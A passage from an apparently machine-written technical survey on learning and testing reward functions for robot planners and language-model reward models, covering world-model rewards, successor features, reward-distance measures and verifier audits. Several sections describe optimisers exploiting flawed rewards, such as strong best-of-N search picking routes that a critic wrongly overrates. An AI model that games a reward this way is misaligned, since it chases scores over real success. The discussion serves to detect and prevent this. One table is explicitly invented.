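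In the large maze, however, the reward was a major limit, since replacing the best learned reward with the true one would have raised the return from 16,150 to 22,694. The planner also limited the results. Even with the true reward, it often got stuck before reaching the best corner. Diffuser's training data rarely covered that corner, and its predictions of the maze's dynamics were least accurate there. Because of this gap in the data, Oliveira had to use Diffuser's own plans as the expert examples, which included some moves that were impossible in the real maze.

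The running task shows most clearly why a distance between rewards can't replace a test of behaviour. The squared-error reward and AIRL's were equally far from the true reward, at 0.76, but their returns were −39 and 1,298, respectively. The distance uses a fixed set of trajectories, and a planner may visit quite different ones. Oliveira also notes that shaping can change this distance even when it leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

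Nuti and colleagues improved a planner on the same running task, though only from 30.4 to 31.7. Unlike Oliveira's, their reward network takes the noise level as an input, which exact step values require. Oliveira tried adding this input and saw no learning, so the reason for the failure is still unclear. The thesis trains a new reward in each environment, so it tests whether the method works in different settings, not whether one reward transfers between them.

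### Using a broadly trained judge

A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, can judge a plan for a task that nobody has demonstrated. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) combines such a judge with a world model, a network that predicts, as video, what will happen if the robot carries out a plan. The judge, Gemini 3.0 Flash, is also part of the generator because it proposes the plans.

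The planner first prompts the model for a sequence of simple moves, such as moving to an object and grasping it. The world model predicts a video of the result, and the judge checks it for mistakes. If the video shows a can hitting the rim of a basket, for example, the judge raises the gripper's path. The planner then tries small variations of the corrected move and predicts the outcome of each, and the judge chooses among them. Where possible, the prediction continues past the grasp attempt, because a successful grasp is much easier to judge than a gripper about to attempt one.

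The researchers compared this planner with systems that choose among proposals from policies trained on demonstrations. Of these, GPC-RANK used the same world model and kind of judge as this planner, and DREAMSTEER used VLAC, a critic model for robots. They also compared it with a planner that used the vision-language model's proposals without predicting their outcomes. The table gives success rates in three simulated settings and on a real robot arm. The "combined tasks" join two tasks that the robot had learned separately.

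| System | Combined tasks | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC-RANK | 12.0% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| DREAMSTEER | 20.0% | 10.7% | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Vision-language planner without predictions | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| World Action Planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

GPC-RANK's poor results show that a broadly trained judge is not enough. When the objects moved, the trained policies often kept reaching for the objects' old positions, so the judge had few good proposals to choose from. World Action Planner used the same kind of judge with better proposals and a different search, and had an 82% success rate on new layouts, so the generator and sampler made a large difference here. DREAMSTEER's robot critic did somewhat better than GPC-RANK's general-purpose judge, but it too succeeded on only about one new layout in ten.

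Once the proposals were good, letting the judge examine predicted outcomes also raised success on new layouts from 37.7% to 82%. The judge needed no training on the new tasks, but the world model did. For the simulated tasks, the researchers trained it on 50 exploratory attempts in the new environment. For the real arm, they used ten failed attempts at placing a green can.

In another test, the researchers gave VLMPC, an earlier planner, exact outcomes from the simulator and the same vision-language model as its judge. With 16 candidates per decision, VLMPC succeeded on 50% of new layouts, far below World Action Planner's 82% with six candidates. On new tasks the two were almost level, at 76% and 78%. The better search therefore made a large difference on new layouts but very little on new tasks.

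Zhang and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified model, learning dynamics can help more than imitation when there are many tasks, because each recorded movement improves the predictions for every task, while an expert demonstration helps only with the task it shows. But this advantage requires a reward that already works on unseen tasks. A planner that had to learn each task's reward separately would lose the advantage, so a judge with broad knowledge is very useful.

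The approach's main weakness is that the judge sees only predicted images. If the world model shows the office robot passing through the glass partition, the judge may approve a plan that ends in a collision. In the paper's error analysis, trying more candidates makes the final adjustment more precise but does not reduce errors in the predictions or in the judge's ranking.

### Turning a world model into a reward

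A world model can also provide the reward. *RoboScape-R* (Tang, Shang and colleagues, 2025) uses two world models to train robot policies. The first takes a starting image and an instruction, such as "put the peach on the plate", and generates a video of the task being completed. The last frame becomes the goal image. The second predicts the results of the robot's actions. The reward increases as the predicted scene gets closer to the goal image, and the robot receives a bonus when the second model predicts that the task is complete.

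They trained the models on more than 300,000 simulated trajectories with 20 objects, two containers and two tables, keeping a fifth of the scenes for testing. To compare reward types, they plotted four rewards over one successful attempt in a new scene:

| Reward | How it works | Result in the new scene |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Calculates progress from the simulator's exact state | Worked well |
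| World-model | Compares the scene with a generated goal image and predicts completion | Worked well |
| Embedding-based | Predicts hand-written reward labels from a world model's internal features | Worse |
| Proxy-based | Predicts hand-written reward labels from images with a separate small network | Worst |

The ranking makes sense because a hand-written rule that uses the exact positions of the objects doesn't depend on what they look like, while the small network had never seen the new scene. But a real robot rarely knows these positions, so the world-model reward would be more useful outside a simulator. The evidence is thin because it comes from a single successful trajectory, which can't show whether the reward would also give high scores to failures.

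In new scenes, a large policy trained with the world models averaged about 87% success over four tasks, compared with 57% for the same policy trained in an ordinary simulator with hand-written rewards. In familiar scenes, the averages were 95% and 93%. The policy trained with the world models was also trained in more environments, so the gap in new scenes can't be attributed to the reward alone.

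A test with two tasks gives better evidence for using a single type of reward. In the simulator, each task had its own hand-written reward. Training on both tasks with these rewards raised the success rates for picking up and placing objects but lowered those for moving objects to a target, from 77% to 64% with one object and from 79% to 62.5% with another. With the world-model reward, all the rates rose. Tang and colleagues argue that the hand-written rewards were not on a common scale, so training favoured one task and made the policy worse at the other.

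The world models stay reliable for only about 300 frames, or 12 seconds at the 25 frames per second used in training. Similarity to a goal image can also mislead the robot. The camera image from just behind the glass partition might be almost the same as the one after a successful trip, so the robot could earn most of the reward without reaching the dock.

### Keeping reward and dynamics separate

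Unlike a return predictor, *successor features* keep what the designer values separate from facts about the environment. They predict how much of each relevant thing a plan will lead to, and the designer fills in the values later. The reward for one step is $\phi \cdot w$, where $\phi$ lists the features of the step and $w$ gives the value of each feature. The expected future total of each feature, with later steps discounted by $\gamma$, is

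$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \phi_t\right]$$

for a robot that takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The expected return is simply $\psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$.

For example, suppose the polished corridor takes the robot 20 seconds with an average of 0.3 bumps, and the carpeted one takes 30 seconds with none. If the robot loses 1 point per second and 10 per bump, the corridors score −23 and −30, so the polished one is better. If the designer raises the penalty for a bump to 50, the scores become −35 and −30, and the robot can switch corridors without learning anything new.

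Ordinary successor features still depend on the old dynamics, so the prediction of 20 seconds would be wrong for a robot with legs that slip on the polished floor. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, therefore describe the dynamics with weights too. A floor on which the robot moves as intended 80% of the time could be a mixture of 0.8 of a floor where it never slips and 0.2 of a floor where it always slips sideways. The estimated return becomes

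$$Q = p^\top\,\tau\,w$$

where $p$ holds the dynamics weights, $w$ the reward weights and $\tau$ a learned table of predictions, with a row for each basic kind of dynamics and a column for each feature. (This $\tau$ is not a plan.) To use it in a new building, the designer supplies new values of $p$ and $w$. The table also depends on the policy and dynamics that the robot used as a reference. If these dynamics differ from the new building's, the formula is exact only for the first step.

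The researchers tested this on a grid of three rows and four columns, with one good exit, one bad exit and a small penalty for each move. They trained the method in four environments, which paired a 65% or 95% probability of moving as intended with one of two move penalties. They then tested it on 620 combinations of probability and penalty, nearly all within the range covered by training. The baseline learned from the same four environments but had no input describing the dynamics.

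| Method | Average error in values | Best action chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Robust successor features | 0.063 | 93.6% |
| Baseline with the same training data | 0.131 | 86.7% |
| Trained with varied rewards only | 0.186 | 86.8% |
| Trained with varied dynamics only | 0.263 | 91.3% |

The robust version had roughly half the baseline's error. Some of that advantage came from the true dynamics weights, which the researchers gave it during the test and which the baseline had no way to use. A robot in a new building would first have to estimate those weights.

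The last row again shows that inaccurate values can still lead to good behaviour. Varying only the dynamics during training produced the largest errors but the second-best choices, because an error that raises or lowers all the values together doesn't change which action is best.

Nikulski and colleagues also prove a limit on how much return the robot can lose when both reward and dynamics change. One part of this limit is proportional to

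$$\frac{2\gamma\,\kappa}{(1-\gamma)^3}$$

where $\kappa$ measures the largest mismatch between the new dynamics and any of the reference dynamics, on a scale from 0 to 2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit exceeds the largest possible loss once $\kappa$ passes about 0.011, so it no longer guarantees anything. For comparison, moving as intended 65% of the time instead of 95% is a mismatch of at least 0.6. The method may work well far beyond the range of its guarantee, as it did on the grid, but the designer has to find that out by testing. The limit also uses the worst reference environment rather than the closest, so adding a very unusual one can weaken the guarantee.

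### Choosing an approach for the available data

The choice of approach often depends on the data, but a designer can also combine approaches. For instance, a separately trained world model could predict where a route would lead, and a vision-language model could judge whether it ended well. Any reward still needs testing in environments that were not used to build it.

| Available data | Approach to try | Main risk |
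|---|---|---|
| An expert who can demonstrate the task in several environments | Inverse reinforcement learning with active choice of the next environment | All the environments leave the same part of the reward unknown |
| Many expert and ordinary recordings from the same environment | Relative reward from two diffusion models | The reward omits preferences that experts and ordinary drivers share |
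| Many ordinary recordings and a few expert trajectories | Reward learned by steering one diffusion planner | Training fails outside simple environments |
| Many human comparisons of finished outputs | Reward model built on a pretrained generator | The comparisons say nothing about changed dynamics |
| A description of the task and a few exploratory attempts | Vision-language judge with a world model | The judge approves a plan because the predicted video is wrong |
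| Many simulated trajectories with instructions, across varied scenes | World-model reward | A failed attempt looks similar to the goal image |
| Known reward features and measurements of the new dynamics | Robust successor features | The new dynamics are not a mixture of the ones in the model |

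## Testing a reward before and during use

Designers usually test a reward on a fixed set of examples, such as pairs of recorded routes where they already know which is better. High accuracy on this set is evidence only about similar routes. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that optimising a reward inevitably changes which cases it has to score.

### How a low test error can hide a high regret

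In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri and colleagues (2024) prove that a reward can have a low expected error on its data and still permit a policy with high regret. A short calculation shows when this can happen. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and $D(x)$ is the share of plan $x$ in the test data. The expected error is

$$\varepsilon = \sum_x D(x)\,|\hat r(x) - r^*(x)|$$

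A plan adds at most $D(x)$ to the sum, however inaccurate its reward is. The regret can therefore be high when a bad plan that is rare in the data gets too high a reward and the search is strong enough to find it.

Suppose one test route in 2,000 drops off the edge of a loading bay. The critic gives it a 1 instead of a 0, scores every successful route correctly at 0.9, and makes no other mistakes. Its expected error is only 0.0005. Best-of-4 selects a route that drops off the edge on 0.2% of trips, best-of-1,000 on 39%, and best-of-5,000 on 92%.

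A low error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every plan well enough. If the expected error is $\varepsilon$ and each plan makes up at least a share $m$ of the data, the reward is wrong by at most $\varepsilon/m$ on any plan, so maximising it loses at most $2\varepsilon/m$. But with a million equally common plans, keeping that loss below 0.1 would require an expected error below $5 \times 10^{-8}$. Limiting the search is more practical. If the test data come from the generator, the quantilizer's guarantee applies here too. A sampler that makes no plan more than $M$ times as likely as the generator does will return plans with an expected error of at most $M\varepsilon$.

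Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, deliberately built a reward with this kind of flaw. Their "Mirage" reward matches the true reward everywhere in a simulated maze except at one spot far from the usual paths, where it is higher than at the goal. Training on it gave an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for the true reward.

### Comparing two rewards directly

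When the true reward is available, as it often is in a simulator, the designer can measure how far the learned reward is from it. Subtracting one from the other is misleading because two rewards can differ greatly and still have the same best behaviour, as when one is double the other. Two rewards can also be almost equal and make opposite behaviour best, as when one is tiny and the other is its negative.

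EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ignores scale and shaping. It first replaces each reward $R$ with a standard form:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently. Suppose shaping raises the potential of $s$ by one point. The reward for leaving $s$ and the average reward for leaving $s$ both fall by one point, and the formula subtracts the average, so the change cancels. EPIC then compares the two standardised rewards over a set of test moves, using the same correlation formula as Oliveira's test. A distance of 0 means perfect agreement, and 1 means exact opposites.

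The choice of test moves can reverse the result. In the earlier three-state example, the standard form of the true reward is positive for arriving at A and negative for arriving at B, while the shaped reward is still positive for action $a$ and negative for action $b$. The two rewards agree perfectly on moves recorded before the actions swap destinations, so the distance is 0, but it is 1 on moves recorded after the swap.

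Gleave and colleagues prove that optimising the learned reward instead of the true one costs at most

$$\frac{16\,K\,\lVert R\rVert_2}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\text{EPIC}}$$

where $\lVert R\rVert_2$ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward on the test moves. $K$ is the largest factor by which either optimal policy makes a move more common than it is in the test. The bound holds under new dynamics, but only if the test includes the moves that the new dynamics allow. It is also loose. With $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1, a root-mean-square reward of 0.5 and $K = 10$, it guarantees nothing once the distance passes 0.025.

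"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in a maze, using moves from a random policy, an expert policy and a mixture of the two. A second maze has its wall in a different place. AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) is a method that tries to separate reward from shaping.

| Reward | EPIC, random | EPIC, expert | EPIC, mixture | Return, original maze | Return, new maze |
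|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from numerical labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, states only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

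For the four learned rewards, a low distance went with a good return in both mazes. Only the mixture exposed Mirage, because the mixture often got past the wall like the expert and then wandered like the random driver. Judging a reward by the policy trained alongside it is also risky. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, but new policies trained on the finished rewards did badly.

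### Taking the dynamics into account

EPIC can be unreliable for learned rewards because its standard form uses impossible moves, such as a robot teleporting across a room. A reward network has never seen such moves, so its scores for them are close to arbitrary. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, propose DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance), which uses a model of the dynamics to draw realistic next states:

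$$C_T(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S'') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S',A,S'')\big]$$

Here $S'$ is a state that can follow $s$, and $S''$ is one that can follow $s'$. The last term can still pair states that do not follow each other, but these pairs are much closer to real moves than EPIC's random pairs. The final step is the same correlation.

In a task with a simulated arm, one learned reward led to a return of 82.3 and another to 32.8. DARD correctly rated the first as closer to the true reward, with distances of 0.050 and 0.064, while EPIC wrongly rated the second as closer, with distances of 0.182 and 0.165. But the small difference between the DARD distances gave little indication of how much worse the second reward would perform.

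DARD assumes the dynamics will stay much the same. It also gives the three-state example a distance of 0 when computed with the old dynamics and moves, so a designer who expects a change has to supply a model of the new environment. Wulfe and colleagues found that DARD works poorly when neighbouring moves have almost equal rewards, because noise in the learned reward then dominates the comparison. Such small differences are common in robot tasks with short time steps and a reward for getting closer to a goal.

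STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of distances that Skalse and colleagues introduced, also ignores how a reward divides its payments among an action's possible outcomes, provided the average stays the same. One version starts with

$$c(R)(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') - V^\pi(s) + \gamma V^\pi(S')\big]$$

where $V^\pi$ is the value of each state under a fixed policy, such as random driving, and $S'$ follows the dynamics of the environment under test. STARC then divides the result by its overall size and measures the difference between the two standardised rewards.

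When a learned reward prefers the worse of two policies, the loss in true return is at most $U \times d$ times the gap between the best and worst possible returns, where $d$ is the STARC distance between the learned and true rewards and $U$ is a constant for the environment. If $U$ is 2, returns span 50 points and $d$ is 0.05, the loss is at most 5 points. The worst-case loss also has a lower limit of the same form, so a large distance means that some pair of policies would produce a large loss. EPIC has no such lower limit, and its upper limit depends on the size of individual rewards, which shaping can inflate without changing the spread of returns.

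Skalse and colleagues compared the distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. Changing how EPIC measures size and difference lowered its correlation to 0.052. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated STARC distance between the true reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90 because of sampling noise, when it should have been 0. The estimates still ranked all the test rewards in the expected order. A designer can therefore use such estimates to rank rewards, but should be wary of setting a fixed pass mark.

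Skalse and colleagues say STARC takes little computation, but Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, say that estimating the values can take about as much computation as learning a policy. They add that EPIC and DARD become unreliable when the data contain few of the possible moves. For example, a 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 ordered pairs of states, but a robot that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different moves. Nyanhongo and colleagues' distance, SRRD, adds further averages to the standard form to handle these gaps.

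These distances ignore differences in shaping and scale, which can both matter in guided search. Shaping can change the ranking of plans that stop short of the dock. According to *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), shaping is guaranteed to be harmless in finite episodes only if every final state has a potential of zero. Scale matters because the right $\beta$ depends on it. Even when the distance is small, the reward therefore still needs to be tested with the planner that will use it.

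### Does accuracy predict performance?

Reward models for language usually score whole answers, and researchers judge them mainly by ranking accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the better answer gets the higher score. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well this predicts regret. They trained ten reward models on comparisons with different shares of the labels reversed, then used each in turn as the true reward for the other nine. The rank correlation between accuracy and performance was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO, a common method for training a language model against a reward. Reward models with similar accuracy still often led to quite different performance.

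The choice of test questions also mattered. For best-of-N on maths problems, accuracy on maths questions correlated with performance at 0.61, but accuracy on chat questions correlated at only 0.29. Comparing middling answers with poor ones best predicted performance for best-of-N, while comparing very good answers with middling ones worked better for PPO. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO optimises harder, so the ranking of the best answers matters more. A much larger best-of-N search might need a harder test for the same reason.

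*RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found a stronger link. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score correlated at 0.87 with average performance when each model selected the best of 16 answers. But the score was much less useful for predicting the results of PPO training. Among 17 reward models, those scoring between 49.8 and 68.5 performed about equally well in training, and some of the highest scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy.

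The link between ranking accuracy and the gain in true reward can be even weaker. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) trained four language models with 13 reward models each. They adjusted ranking accuracy to ignore errors that are harmless according to their theory. This usually made it a better predictor of the gain, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

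Their explanation is that the same error can affect different methods differently. An overrated answer that the policy almost never produces has little influence on this kind of training, at least for a limited time, but it could win in a large best-of-N search. Scoring a mediocre answer too low can even speed up training by stopping the policy from settling on it. The spread of scores also matters in training. According to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), an accurate reward model can train a policy slowly if it gives the policy's answers nearly equal scores. Best-of-N would still work, since it uses only the order of the scores.

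Ranking accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to discard poor rewards before a small search. The evidence comes from 16 candidates, so it does not show that ranking accuracy can be used to choose between good rewards for a search over thousands of candidates.

### A test before deployment

To find out how the office robot's reward will work elsewhere, the designer has to test it on the routes that the planner will choose there:

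1. Set aside whole buildings before training the generator or the reward. Splitting routes at random would put nearly identical corridors in both the training data and the test.
2. Test a changed appearance with the old dynamics, changed dynamics with the old appearance, and both changes together.
3. Run the actual sampler at several strengths, including some greater than the robot will use, and compare the average learned and true rewards at each, as when setting the strength of the search.
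4. Measure ranking accuracy on the routes returned at each strength.
5. Add routes from random and expert drivers, to reach places that the current sampler misses but a later one might find.

The number of buildings matters more than the number of routes. If a reward fails in one building in ten, a test in five buildings has a 59% chance of missing the problem. It takes 29 buildings without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in ten.

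Testing appearance separately from dynamics makes errors easy to spot. A new carpet doesn't change which route is best, so a large change in a route's score is an error. New dynamics can change the best route, so the designer has to compare the scores with new true rewards. If the reward fails only when the carpet changes, it probably relies on a visual feature that merely accompanied success. Liu and colleagues looked for such features by hiding patches of the camera image one at a time and measuring how much each mattered. They trusted the method only if the background mattered less than the gripper and the points of contact.

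The table shows invented results for one held-out building. The learned reward estimates the chance of success. To measure ranking accuracy, the designer repeats the search many times and pairs returned routes that succeeded with ones that failed.

| Candidates (N) | Average learned reward | Success rate | Ranking accuracy on returned routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 30% | 94% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 61% | 90% |
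| 16 | 0.82 | 76% | 74% |
| 64 | 0.91 | 70% | 55% |
| 256 | 0.96 | 52% | 38% |

A standard test scores ordinary routes, like those from a single unguided candidate, so it would report 94% accuracy however strong the search. But with 256 candidates, the reward ranks a failed route above a successful one in 62% of pairs. The average score matches the success rate almost exactly with one candidate but is 44 percentage points too high with 256. This reward would be useful in a search with 16 candidates but harmful in one with several hundred.

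### Checking the reward during use

Once the robot is working, the designer can no longer simulate every route in a perfect copy of the building, but can still record whether each trip succeeds. A learned reward that keeps rising while the success rate stays flat is a typical sign of over-optimisation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) measures over-optimisation as the gap between the optimised score and a held-out reference reward.

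The gap can also grow for other reasons, such as more people in the corridors. To separate these causes, the designer can run a weaker search on a random share of trips. If the weaker search succeeds as often as the full search, the full search's higher scores are not producing more successes. If both searches do worse than before, the building or the generator may have changed. With 1,000 trips for each search and a success rate near 76%, the standard error of the difference is about 2 percentage points, so this check can detect a 5-point difference but not a 1-point difference.

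The check should use a different source of information from the one that trained the reward. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that when human approval is used both to train and to evaluate a reward, the failures are correlated. If people mistake a reflection in the glass for open floor, they may approve the same bad routes during training and evaluation. A sensor that detects charging current at the dock would not make that mistake. The designer should also check some trips at random, because investigating only complaints would miss failures that nobody reports.

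Disagreement between independently trained rewards is another warning sign, and it can be detected before the robot moves. Suppose five of these rewards score a route 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. The spread suggests that the training data did not determine how good the route is, so the robot can choose another route or ask for help. Disagreement is a good way to find places missing from the data, because networks with different random initial weights often extrapolate differently there.

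### What an ensemble misses

An ensemble, a group of rewards used together, cannot reveal an error that all its members share. If five critics were all trained only in buildings without glass, even their lowest score for a route with glass may be too high.

The same problem can make a partly shared error look too small. Suppose each of $m$ rewards has an error with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average's error and the expected variance between members are

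$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

With five rewards and a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of $0.92\sigma$, but the spread between the rewards is only about $0.45\sigma$. Adding more rewards never brings the typical error of the average below $0.89\sigma$.

Agreement is therefore stronger evidence when the members have different blind spots. The designer could train them in different buildings, or give one a camera and another a sonar sensor that detects glass. Running the same verifier again adds less, because repeated calls on the same candidate are not independent (*Sample, Mix, or Verify?*). Gleave and colleagues suggest that when several methods learn similar rewards, the largest group is more likely to be correct. This is a useful hint if the methods use different data, but a gap common to all their data could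 also explain the agreement.

### When a better policy makes an audit worse

Checking against the true outcome can itself mislead if the reward measures only part of success. Cieślak and Łubiński (2026), in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, study verifiers for tasks with two requirements. For example, a route has to be safe and also has to end at the dock, but the robot's critic judges only safety. An audit that compares its scores with overall success measures

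$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

AUC is the area under the ROC curve, and $q$ is the share of failed routes that are safe but miss the dock. The critic is meant only to rank successful routes above unsafe ones, and $A_{\text{own}}$ measures how well it does this. $A_{\text{cross}}$ measures how well it ranks successful routes above safe routes that miss the dock. A perfect safety check gives all safe routes the same score, so its $A_{\text{cross}}$ is 0.5 and its AUC is $1-q/2$.

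As the generator learns to avoid collisions, more of the remaining failures are safe routes to the wrong place. If $q$, the share of failures that are safe, rises from 0.2 to 0.95, the AUC of a perfect safety check falls from 0.9 to about 0.53, barely better than chance. Cieślak and Łubiński observed the same effect on GSM8K maths problems with a verifier that checked answer format. Training raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers from 30% to 65%, while the verifier's AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51. Its ability to detect badly formatted answers hardly changed, going from 0.997 to 0.995.

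The audit can even score a worse verifier above a better one. In an engine-design task, the exact feasibility check had an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 and a learned one had 0.966. The learned check also happened to carry a little information about the other requirement, with an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.519 instead of 0.5. By the formula, the learned check should score higher in the audit once $q$ exceeds 0.64. At the observed $q$ of 0.97, the learned check scored 0.532 and the exact check scored 0.515.

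Acting on such an audit can do damage. Cieślak and Łubiński retrained verifiers that detect when heart-signal processing programs exceed limits on memory or running time. The programs came from two language models, Llama and Phi, and the verifiers were neural networks and decision trees. The table gives the verifiers' AUC on the models' original outputs.

| Retraining data | Llama, network | Llama, trees | Phi, network | Phi, trees |
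|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retraining | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New outputs labelled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New outputs labelled by the limits alone | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same labels, plus older outputs | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The verifiers retrained on overall success raised the share of choices that broke the limits by 1 to 6 percentage points when they helped choose among 16 programs. Correct labels were not always enough, because the improved language models rarely produced programs that broke the limits, so the new data contained few such programs to learn from. Adding older outputs restored those examples and prevented the damage.

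Retraining can still be useful. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a small experiment in which a reward model lost accuracy as the policy moved away from its training data, and the true reward began to fall. Retraining the reward model on data weighted towards the current policy's outputs produced a nearly optimal policy within three rounds. That reward model was learning the whole objective, so its labels measured what it was meant to predict.

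Cieślak and Łubiński recommend judging a verifier on the failures it is supposed to catch and keeping examples of those failures for retraining. Finding enough examples can take a lot of labeling. If 95% of the robot's failed routes are safe, the designer has to label about 2,000 failures to find 100 unsafe ones. Reusing stored collisions from earlier versions takes less work. The evidence that retraining can do harm comes mainly from the heart-signal benchmark and small verifiers, and the researchers did not retrain a verifier the size of a language model.

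The audit can fail in the same way even if the generator never changes. A search that selects safe routes returns few that end in collisions, so an audit of the returned routes contains few unsafe examples. The designer can avoid this by simulating a random sample of the rejected routes and including the collisions in the audit.
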